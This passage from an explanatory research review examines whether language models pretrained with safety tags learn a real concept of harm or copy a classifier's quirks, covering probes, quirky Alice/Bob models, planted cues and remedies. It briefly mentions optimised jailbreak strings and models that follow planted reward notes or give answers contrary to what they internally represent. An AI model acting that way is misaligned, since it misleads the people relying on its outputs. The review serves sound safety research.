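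| After chat and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths training | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

An algorithm found the attack strings in the last row by searching for text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The results on these strings are an exception to the general finding that SafeBeam works best with early tags. Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining.

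Early measures didn't noticeably damage general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when the measures started at 0% and 36.1% with safe text only. Under ordinary sampling, models with early measures complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused these requests somewhat more often, but a larger share of the answers they did give were helpful.

Sam and colleagues suggest that early training strengthens the link between the tag and genuinely unsafe content, which lets SafeBeam filter more precisely. This explanation fits the better answers more closely than the extra refusals. A model that had learned the classifier's false positives more thoroughly would also refuse more harmless requests.

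The probes used each model's final-layer activations on web passages labelled safe or unsafe. They separated the two kinds of passage best in models that had seen tags from the start. Without tags, an early start helped only slightly. The trends were similar in the first and middle layers, but separation was greatest in the final layer.

An earlier start also means more exposure. The model that started at 0% had the safety measures for all 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60% had them for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because more exposure didn't consistently make models safer. That is a fair argument for ordinary sampling, where the best start was often in the middle. But it doesn't rule out exposure as the explanation for the probe results, because separation improved the earlier the measures began, which more exposure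 would also produce.

### Why a clean separation fits both answers

These probes used GPT-4o-mini's safety scores as labels, and the same scores were the reference for the classifiers that supplied the tags. If GPT-4o-mini makes a consistent error that those classifiers copied, a model that learned the error will score better on this test.

The earlier example of a million sentences, with its 80% catch rate and 2% false-positive rate, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one model's activations reveal only whether a person would judge a sentence harmful, and another's reveal only the classifier's verdict. With yes-or-no probe outputs and ties counted as half, the AUCs would be:

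| What the activations reveal | Scored against the classifier's labels | Scored against human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The concept | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| The classifier's rule | 1.00 | 0.89 |

When the labels come from the classifier, the model that has learned the concept of harm better gets the lower score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 could come from learning either the concept or the classifier's quirks, but in this example only learning the quirks can raise the score above 0.81. The problem is milder in the actual study because the labels came from GPT-4o-mini, so learning errors peculiar to the classifiers that imitated it wouldn't help the probe.

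The way a model predicts tokens also gives a reason to expect a clean separation. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations by a list of weights for that token. The weights for the warning token therefore act much like a linear probe that pretraining has fitted to the classifier's verdicts. For these weights to work, the final layer has to represent the predicted verdict in a form that a weighted sum can recover. This would be true whether the model predicted the verdict from a concept of harm or from a list of words.

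*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that probes trained on examples placed in a template worked nearly as well as probes trained on models' exact messages, and concluded that the probes had extracted the concept of harmfulness and hadn't overfitted to formatting. The comparison does address formatting, but WildGuard, another harm classifier, labeled the models' responses, so the probes could equally have learned WildGuard's rule.

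### Models trained to err on cue

A better experiment needs two sets of labels and a test on the cases where they differ. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for this purpose in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a simple wrong rule when it contained "Bob".

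Some of Bob's rules closely resemble a harm classifier's surface cues. He calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words, whatever the reviewer thought. In the inference task, he says that two sentences contradict each other if the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

The main test had three steps:

1. They trained a probe to predict the correct answers, using only prompts with Alice.
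2. They applied the same probe to prompts with Bob.
3. They scored it on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so that an AUC of 1 meant the probe followed the truth and 0 meant it followed Bob's rule.

In the middle layers, the probes' predictions usually still matched the truth when the model gave Bob's answer. In later layers, they sometimes matched the model's output instead. The choice of layer can therefore change the conclusion, and a final-layer probe like the one Sam and colleagues relied on most is poorly suited to finding a concept that the model represents but doesn't use in its output.

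The best method compared the model's activations after each of the two possible answers. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between Bob's contexts and Alice's. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The best method scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one that had learned Alice's. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap. It recovered 92% for the reviews and 86% for the inference task, the two tasks with rules based on words, but only 40% for science questions, where Bob accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage.

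This is direct evidence that a model can represent the truth and still give answers based on a surface cue. But the models were also trained to answer correctly for Alice, which favours that outcome. A tag-conditioned model, by contrast, never sees a tag based on human judgement, so it has to learn any concept of harm from the rest of its training text, while the classifier's tags influence it from the start.

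The training method also matters. Mallen and colleagues mostly added small, trained adjustments to a finished model. When they retrained all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best probing method in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%. The drop is modest, but pretraining with tags changes a model far more than either method.

The same test would work on a tag-conditioned model with human labels in place of Alice's answers. Researchers would train a probe on passages where people and the classifier agree, then apply it to the disagreement set. If the probe classified the landlord paragraph as harmful and the report of the councillor's insult as harmless, the activations would contain information beyond the classifier's rule.

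### Toxic text gives the concept a clearer direction

Whether a model has a concept of toxicity that a probe can find depends partly on how much toxic text it has read. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about 1 billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, so every model saw the same amount of ordinary text.

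Their hypothesis concerns how a model fits many features into limited space. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v has length 1, so entanglement ranges from 0 (at right angles to every other direction) to 1 (on the same line as another direction). In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became much less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If the same is true of toxicity, a model trained on very little toxic text may represent it along nearly the same direction as something unrelated.

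To test this in the larger models, the team used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen to train probes on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Adding 4chan posts raised average accuracy by about one percentage point, and more heads reached high accuracy. The gain is small, but it is better evidence about the concept than the probes on tagged models provide. People labelled the texts, and a list of swear words would be little help in detecting ToxiGen's hatred, much of which contains no offensive vocabulary.

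The team then steered the models by shifting 30 heads away from toxicity as they wrote. They compared the results with their own versions of MEDA and INST, the two tagging methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and lower loss means better prediction of ordinary web text:

| Model | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
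| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| MEDA | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| INST | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was the most toxic before steering but less toxic than either tagged model afterward. Strong steering reduced its ToxiGen score to 2.6 but raised its loss to 3.23. The steered models became more toxic again when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data. Perspective graded all the outputs, so these scores have the weakness described earlier, but the probe results do not.

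Li and colleagues didn't probe their tagged models, but their results suggest that tagging has an advantage over filtering, because a tag-conditioned model is trained on the flagged text and can form a clearer representation of toxicity. But the tag isn't necessarily connected to that representation.

### The probability of the tag as a readout

When a model predicts the tag itself, researchers can find out what it has learned the tag to mean by reading the probability it assigns to the tag, so they don't need to train a probe.

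A well-trained model assigns the first warning token, of the kind Maini and colleagues used, a probability of about 0.05 times its estimate of the chance that the classifier flagged the passage. Dividing that probability by 0.05 recovers the estimate.

A model that has learned the concept of harm, but nothing about the classifier except its error rates in the million-sentence example, would give the warning token a probability of 0.04 after the landlord paragraph (80% of 0.05) and 0.001 after the councillor's sentence (2% of 0.05). A model that perfectly copies a classifier that misjudges both passages would give about 0 and 0.05. The two models rank the passages in opposite order, so even a badly calibrated readout could distinguish them.

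In designs with the tag before the text, Bayes' rule gives a similar readout:

odds(bad | x) = [p(x | bad) / p(x | good)] × [P(bad) / P(good)]

Researchers score the same sentence twice, once after each tag. In the example, "good" sentences are 18.5 times as common as "bad" ones, so a sentence must be 18.5 times as probable after the "bad" tag as after the "good" tag for the two labels to be equally likely. The model uses these same probabilities to write, so this readout is closely tied to its behaviour. Xu and colleagues' finding about dialect suggests using the readout to score sentences with the same meaning in two dialects and see whether the odds differ.

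Maini and colleagues expect the warning token to become "a dedicated indicator of unsafe semantics" because it never appears in safe text. But "safe" here means only that the text passed their classifiers, and further tests would be needed to measure how much of the classifiers' labeling the model reproduces.

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, fine-tune a trained model to write a similar token whenever harmful content has appeared or is about to. They describe the result as a generative classifier that explicitly learns the concept of harmfulness, and report that combining it with a separate classifier reduces correlated failures. A warning token from tagged pretraining may not reduce correlated failures in this way if the separate classifier supplied the tags, since the two would tend to miss the same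 things.

### Can a model hold the concept and obey the classifier?

The readout shows what the model associates with the tag, and a probe trained on human labels shows what else the model's activations encode. If a model had learned the concept but still predicted the tag as the classifier would assign it, the landlord paragraph would score high on the probe, but the model would give the warning token a low probability.

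Chat models already show a split of this kind. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgement of harm. Changing the activations and observing the effect gives stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, which shows only that the information is present.

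A model's internal judgement of harm can differ from its behaviour in both directions. Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed their internal judgement of harm. A forum post on the same work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, adds that a model may refuse an instruction it internally judges harmless. Similarly, a tag-conditioned model that copies a classifier's false positive could avoid the word "gay" under the acceptable tag while representing a sentence containing it as harmless.

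*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on ordinary, harmless datasets, including the maths problems that undid most of the safety training in Maini and colleagues' ordinary model. The fine-tuned models refused less, but probes could still detect harmful requests. The study fitted some probes before fine-tuning and applied them unchanged afterwards to test whether the original direction still worked. It also fitted control probes for request length, which is almost unrelated to harm.

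Information can remain in a model after the behaviour that depended on it is gone, so detecting it with a probe gives little evidence of how the model uses it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), newly trained probes could still detect toxicity in 1-billion-parameter models that had been trained against it. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show whether the method removed toxic reasoning or only changed the output.

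A small gap between a probe and the model's output shouldn't count as evidence of a hidden concept. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared probes for factual truth with models' stated answers and found that most disagreements arose where one of the two was uncertain. For a tag-conditioned model, convincing evidence would be a probe and an output that disagree on many passages of the same kind, with both equally confident.

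A model can therefore represent the concept and still follow the classifier's rule, and large tag-conditioned models probably do both for some quirks. Their training text includes many examples of people reacting to insults and prejudice, which helps them learn the concept, while the training objective still rewards predicting the classifier's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from its activations, which is consistent with this. A small model trained on few examples of polite prejudice is less likely to have learned that concept, and if it hasn't, a probe can't recover it.

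## How could concept and quirk be told apart, and which remedies help?

Probes can show whether a model represents harm, but only its behaviour on passages where the classifier and human raters disagree shows what it has learned the tag means. Researchers could test this on any finished tag-conditioned model with a few thousand human-rated passages. For a stronger test, they could plant a known error in the tags before pretraining and check whether the models copy it.

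### Testing a finished model

People first rate a set of passages for harm without seeing the classifier's verdicts. Comparing the ratings with the verdicts sorts the passages into four groups: harmful text the classifier flagged, harmful text it missed, harmless text it passed, and false alarms. The missed harmful text and the false alarms make up the disagreement set.

If the tag comes before the text, researchers can calculate the odds of "bad" as described earlier and count a passage as treated as harmful if they exceed 1. For a warning token inserted before 5% of words, the equivalent cut-off is a probability of 0.025. The table shows how many passages each ideal learner would treat as harmful, with invented counts for an example model:

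| Passages (200 of each) | Concept learner | Rule learner | Example model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught harm | 200 | 200 | 188 |
| Harmless text, passed | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| False alarms | 0 | 200 | 130 |
| Missed harm | 200 | 0 | 40 |

The example model follows the classifier on 65% of the false alarms and 80% of the missed harm. The margins of error are about 7 and 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the result.

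The totals can hide differences between quirks. Suppose 80 of the false alarms contain swearing, 60 contain an identity term and 60 quote abuse to report it, like the councillor's sentence. If the model treats 72 of the swearing examples, 50 of the identity-term examples and 8 of the quotations as harmful, it has copied the first two quirks but hardly any of the third.

Most of the work is in finding the passages. At the error rates in the million-sentence example, 37.5% of flagged sentences are harmless, so raters would find 200 false alarms among about 530 flagged sentences. But only 0.84% of passed sentences are harmful, so finding 200 cases of missed harm would mean rating about 23,700 passed sentences. With three raters per sentence, the whole test would take about 73,000 judgements.

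A second classifier, built differently, could flag suspicious sentences among those the first one passed. If a fifth of the flagged sentences were harmful, raters would need to read only 1,000 of them, and the total would fall to about 4,600 judgements. But the sample would leave out any harm that both classifiers miss.

With 200 passages per group, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20%. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% with the same reliability requires nearly 700 passages per group.

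The false alarms need a control, because a model might avoid a whole subject and not just the cue. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, takes examples that contain a cue but whose correct label differs from the cue's usual one. It tests whether the classifier predicts the usual label more often for these examples than for a group without the cue. For harm tags, the best comparison would be pairs of harmless sentences that differ only in the cue, such as "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man".

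Missed harm is harder to interpret, because the model may have copied the classifier's exemption or may have no concept of that kind of harm. A probe trained on human labels can help distinguish these explanations.

Rater errors also matter. If a tenth of the supposed false alarms are really harmful, even a model that has learned the concept perfectly will treat that tenth as harmful.

Researchers can sort the model's own writing in the same way. In the million-sentence example, the concept learner and the perfect copy of the classifier write harmful sentences equally often under the "good" tag, but the sentences fall into different groups:

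| Per 10,000 sentences written under "good" | Concept learner | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the classifier would catch | 67 | 0 |
| Harm it would miss | 17 | 84 |
| False alarms | 198 | 0 |

An ordinary model would write about 192 false alarms. Counting them takes little work because people need to rate only the sentences the classifier flags, about 265 for the concept learner.

### Planting a false cue

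The test above depends on human judgement and on the quirks a classifier happens to have. If experimenters plant the error themselves, they know exactly which tags are wrong. The experiment would have four steps:

1. They choose a common word that has nothing to do with harm, such as "lantern", and put the "bad" tag on every harmless sentence that contains it. They can also plant a blind spot by putting the "good" tag on every harmful sentence that contains some other word.
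2. They pretrain one model with these tags, a second on the same text with the original tags, and a third with the same number of wrong tags on random sentences.
3. They measure how often each model writes "lantern" under the "good" tag.
4. They repeat this with cues of different frequencies, several sizes of model and several random seeds.

The result is a ratio:

retention = frequency of "lantern" under "good" with planted tags / frequency under "good" with original tags

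A retention of 1 means the planted error had no effect. If the experimenters mislabel a share r of the harmless "lantern" sentences, a perfect learner's retention is about 1 − r, so mislabelling 90% of them should leave about a tenth of the usual frequency. A model that falls below that level amplifies the error as well as reproducing it.

The experiment would also show how model size matters. If retention falls as models get larger, larger models are copying the classifier more closely, but if it rises, they are surpassing the classifier, as the largest students in Burns and colleagues' experiments partly did.

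Experimenters can plant several words of different frequencies in one corpus, so testing three model sizes, three seeds and three sets of tags would take 27 pretraining runs. The smallest runs need little compute. A model the size of Korbak and colleagues' needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, or a few hours on one modern data-centre GPU. None of the studies of tagged pretraining described so far includes this experiment.

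### What planted cues do in fine-tuning

In the closest experiment so far, from November 2026, Jia and Wu (*Correct Labels Are Not Enough*) fine-tuned three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions about common sense. Each correct option had the note "(Reward: 5)" beside it, and the others had "(Reward: 0)". All the training answers were correct, so a model could succeed either by solving the question or by using the note.

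When the team moved the note to a wrong option, models trained with notes chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without them. On questions without notes, the models trained with them still answered 72% to 78% correctly on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. A tag-conditioned model could similarly recognise most harm and still depend heavily on a classifier's surface cues.

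Models relied much more on notes when the notes had been more reliable in training. On science questions, a model followed misleading notes 5% of the time if the notes in training had been right half the time, and 95% of the time if they had always been right. On maths problems, reliance rose most sharply as the notes' accuracy increased from about 86% to 94%. A classifier's strongest quirks are comparable to highly reliable notes, because the cue produces the same verdict almost every time.

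In one test, notes on about 61 of 6,000 training questions were enough to have an effect. Accuracy with misleading notes was 48% for one model and 50% for another, compared with 82% and 67% in separate runs without notes.

Jia and Wu planted a cue beside correct answers, whereas a classifier's quirk makes the tag itself wrong. They also worked with finished models, which may already have tended to follow such notes. A model fine-tuned only on general instructions, with no notes, still followed misleading notes 60% of the time. A model pretrained from scratch on tags would start without that tendency.

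*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) found a similar effect in models that rate the quality of images. The training prompts included cues that predicted human ratings, such as a description of the image's source. The trained models' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with human ratings, which fell to about zero when the experimenters reversed the cues. Arbitrary labels such as A and B had a weaker effect.

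Some planted cues do less damage. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of task and planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one condition, correct answers always included an irrelevant date. Accuracy often fell when the rate was 90%, but in some conditions it barely changed or rose. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust, but the team considered that result inconclusive, so the effect of size is unsettled even for fine-tuning.

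### Explaining the error to the model

Inoculation prompting is a way of training on flawed data without learning the flaw. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leave it out when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on restaurant reviews. They selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambience all had sentiment scores of 3 or 4 and the rest had scores of 0 to 2, then reversed the pattern in the test.

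Telling the model during training that reviews about ambience have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Instructions naming the wrong subject, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Tan and colleagues, a separate paper with the same main title, also found that only instructions mentioning the unwanted behaviour were effective. An instruction with very similar wording that didn't describe the behaviour had no protective effect.

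*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as explaining away. Suppose a flawed answer is ten times as common in the training data as in the model's ordinary output. If the added instruction already makes that answer eight times as likely, training only has to raise its probability by a factor of 10/8, or 1.25. Training then puts much less pressure on the model's ordinary behaviour to change.

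The method also reduced harassment in a model that Wichers and colleagues trained on toxic Reddit replies. Four of the five instructions they tried worked, including one to write a "very mean and disrespectful response". The one that didn't work was to write a reply that would "trigger a moderation API". This is only one prompt, but it suggests that describing the harm may work better than describing how a classifier would label it.

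For harm tags, developers could add a phrase such as "flagged for a swear word" wherever a known quirk probably caused the verdict. Nobody appears to have tried this in tagged pretraining, and it may not work as well there. Developers have to know the quirk in advance, and a model can't understand the phrase when pretraining begins. Wichers and colleagues also saw early signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and pretraining is very long.

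Even with the explanation, the harmless sentences with swear words never follow a "good" tag, so a perfect learner wouldn't write them after one. Any benefit would have to come from how real models generalise.

### What each remedy changes

Developers have already used several other possible remedies in tagged pretraining, but none of the studies measured whether they reduced the copying of quirks:

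| Remedy | Status in tagged pretraining | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave uncertain passages untagged | In use, without a separate test | Fewer tags |
| Combine classifiers | In use, without a comparison against one classifier | More false alarms |
| Relabel passages with known cues | Plausible | Needs better labels and knowledge of the quirk |
| Use tags made of ordinary words | Tested for toxicity, not for quirks | Little extra cost |
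| Use a grader independent of the labeller | In use | Reveals errors without correcting them |
| Hold out a kind of harm | Plausible | Leaves some known harm untagged |

#### Uncertain passages and combined classifiers

Prabhumoye and colleagues left the 61% of samples between their two thresholds untagged, which should remove many accidental errors. It won't remove quirks that produce scores outside that range, such as Perspective's high toxicity scores for African-American English, or blind spots where text scores close to zero.

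Disagreement between two classifiers may be a better sign of uncertainty. Suppose both have the error rates in the million-sentence example and make their mistakes independently:

| Tagging rule | Harmful share of "good" text | Harmless share of "bad" text | Untagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier decides | 0.84% | 37.5% | 0% |
| "Bad" if either classifier flags the text | 0.17% | 49.7% | 0% |
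| A tag only if both agree | 0.17% | 1.5% | 5.0% |

The middle row shows the result of taking the higher of two scores, as Maini and colleagues did. Leaving text untagged when the two scores disagree gives equally clean "good" text and almost clean "bad" text.

However, three-quarters of the untagged sentences are harmless, and even a perfect learner won't write them under "good", because none of them follows that tag in training. Developers could have people or a better model tag just this 5% of the corpus. The calculation also assumes independent mistakes, which is too optimistic for classifiers trained on the same data. If both flag the word "gay", they will agree on the wrong tag for harmless sentences that contain it.

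The design with scattered warning tokens works differently because text without the token counts as safe, so leaving a doubtful passage untagged has the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging it.

The best controlled evidence on combining classifiers comes from a study of image generation that filtered the training data instead of tagging it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on different sets of images. When they removed the images that one safety classifier flagged, 16.6% of generated images were still unsafe, mostly in response to prompts designed to produce them. Keeping only images that four classifiers all passed removed another 14.7% of the training images and lowered that rate to 13.6%.

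When the training sets were the same size, the four-classifier rule had a smaller advantage (13.8% against 15.3%). The grader was one of the four classifiers, so the comparison isn't fully independent. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remaining harm to the model's ability to combine safe elements into unsafe images. If language models can do the same with words, even perfect tags wouldn't prevent all harmful output.

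#### Correcting the labels

Relabelling puts harmless sentences back under the "good" tag, so it can change the output of even a model that learns the tags perfectly. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that existing training methods meant to stop a classifier from relying on swear words, identity terms and dialect had limited success. Automatically correcting the labels on tweets in African-American English reduced the classifier's association between the dialect and toxicity, and the team concluded that relabelling biased data works better than debiasing a model trained on it.

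Their experiments used classifiers, not tag-conditioned language models, but the argument also applies to tags. Correcting a known quirk doesn't necessarily require checking the whole corpus. Correcting for the identity term in the earlier calculation would require about 16,600 new labels, few enough for a large language model to supply while people check a sample.

New labels help only if they don't repeat the original error. Raters who don't know a tweet's dialect may repeat it, as Sap and colleagues' experiment with crowdworkers suggests, and a large language model used to label the text may have quirks of its own.

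#### Tags made of ordinary words

A phrase such as "This is a non-toxic post" could lead a model to use the ordinary meaning of the words, but Prabhumoye and colleagues' toxicity scores can't show whether this happened in their experiments.

Jia and Wu's results suggest that meaningful words do little to stop a model from learning a cue, because their models followed the nonsense note "(Florp: 5)" as closely as "(Reward: 5)". The words mattered more after training. A model trained on "Reward" notes followed misleading notes 97% of the time when they used "Reward", 81% when they used "Florp" and 23% when they used "Cost". It had evidently connected the cue with the ordinary meanings of words, at least in part.

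Researchers could use the same approach on a tag-conditioned model by replacing the trained phrase with a new one, such as "This post would not hurt anyone". If the model then writes less harmful text but no longer avoids harmless identity terms, it must be drawing on the phrase's ordinary meaning. Developers could use the new phrase instead of the original tag.

#### Independent graders and held-out harm

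The measured level of harm can depend heavily on the grader. Friedrich and colleagues' four classifiers rated between 9.2% and 19.3% of the same model's images as unsafe, although all four ranked the model trained on filtered data as safer than those trained on the larger sets with unsafe images. Comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate, provided the graders don't share the labeller's quirks.

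Holding out a kind of harm from training tests whether a model has learned something broader than its examples. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite toxic statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, then fine-tuned other models on the rewritten text. They held out disability for testing. For GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 18% on the subjects covered in training and from 40% to 19% on disability.

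The improvement evidently extended to a new subject, but Detoxify both helped select the rewritten texts and scored the models. The fine-tuned model's output was also more repetitive, which could have lowered its score. Insults about disability also share much with insults about race, so a model could do well on the held-out subject by avoiding familiar wording.

A harder test for tagged pretraining would hold out a different form of harm. Developers could tag abuse and threats, leave polite arguments for discrimination untagged, and check whether the trained model gives those arguments higher odds of the "bad" tag than polite arguments about something harmless. A list of offensive words couldn't distinguish the two kinds of argument, so a clear difference would be good evidence that the model had learned more than the classifier's surface cues.
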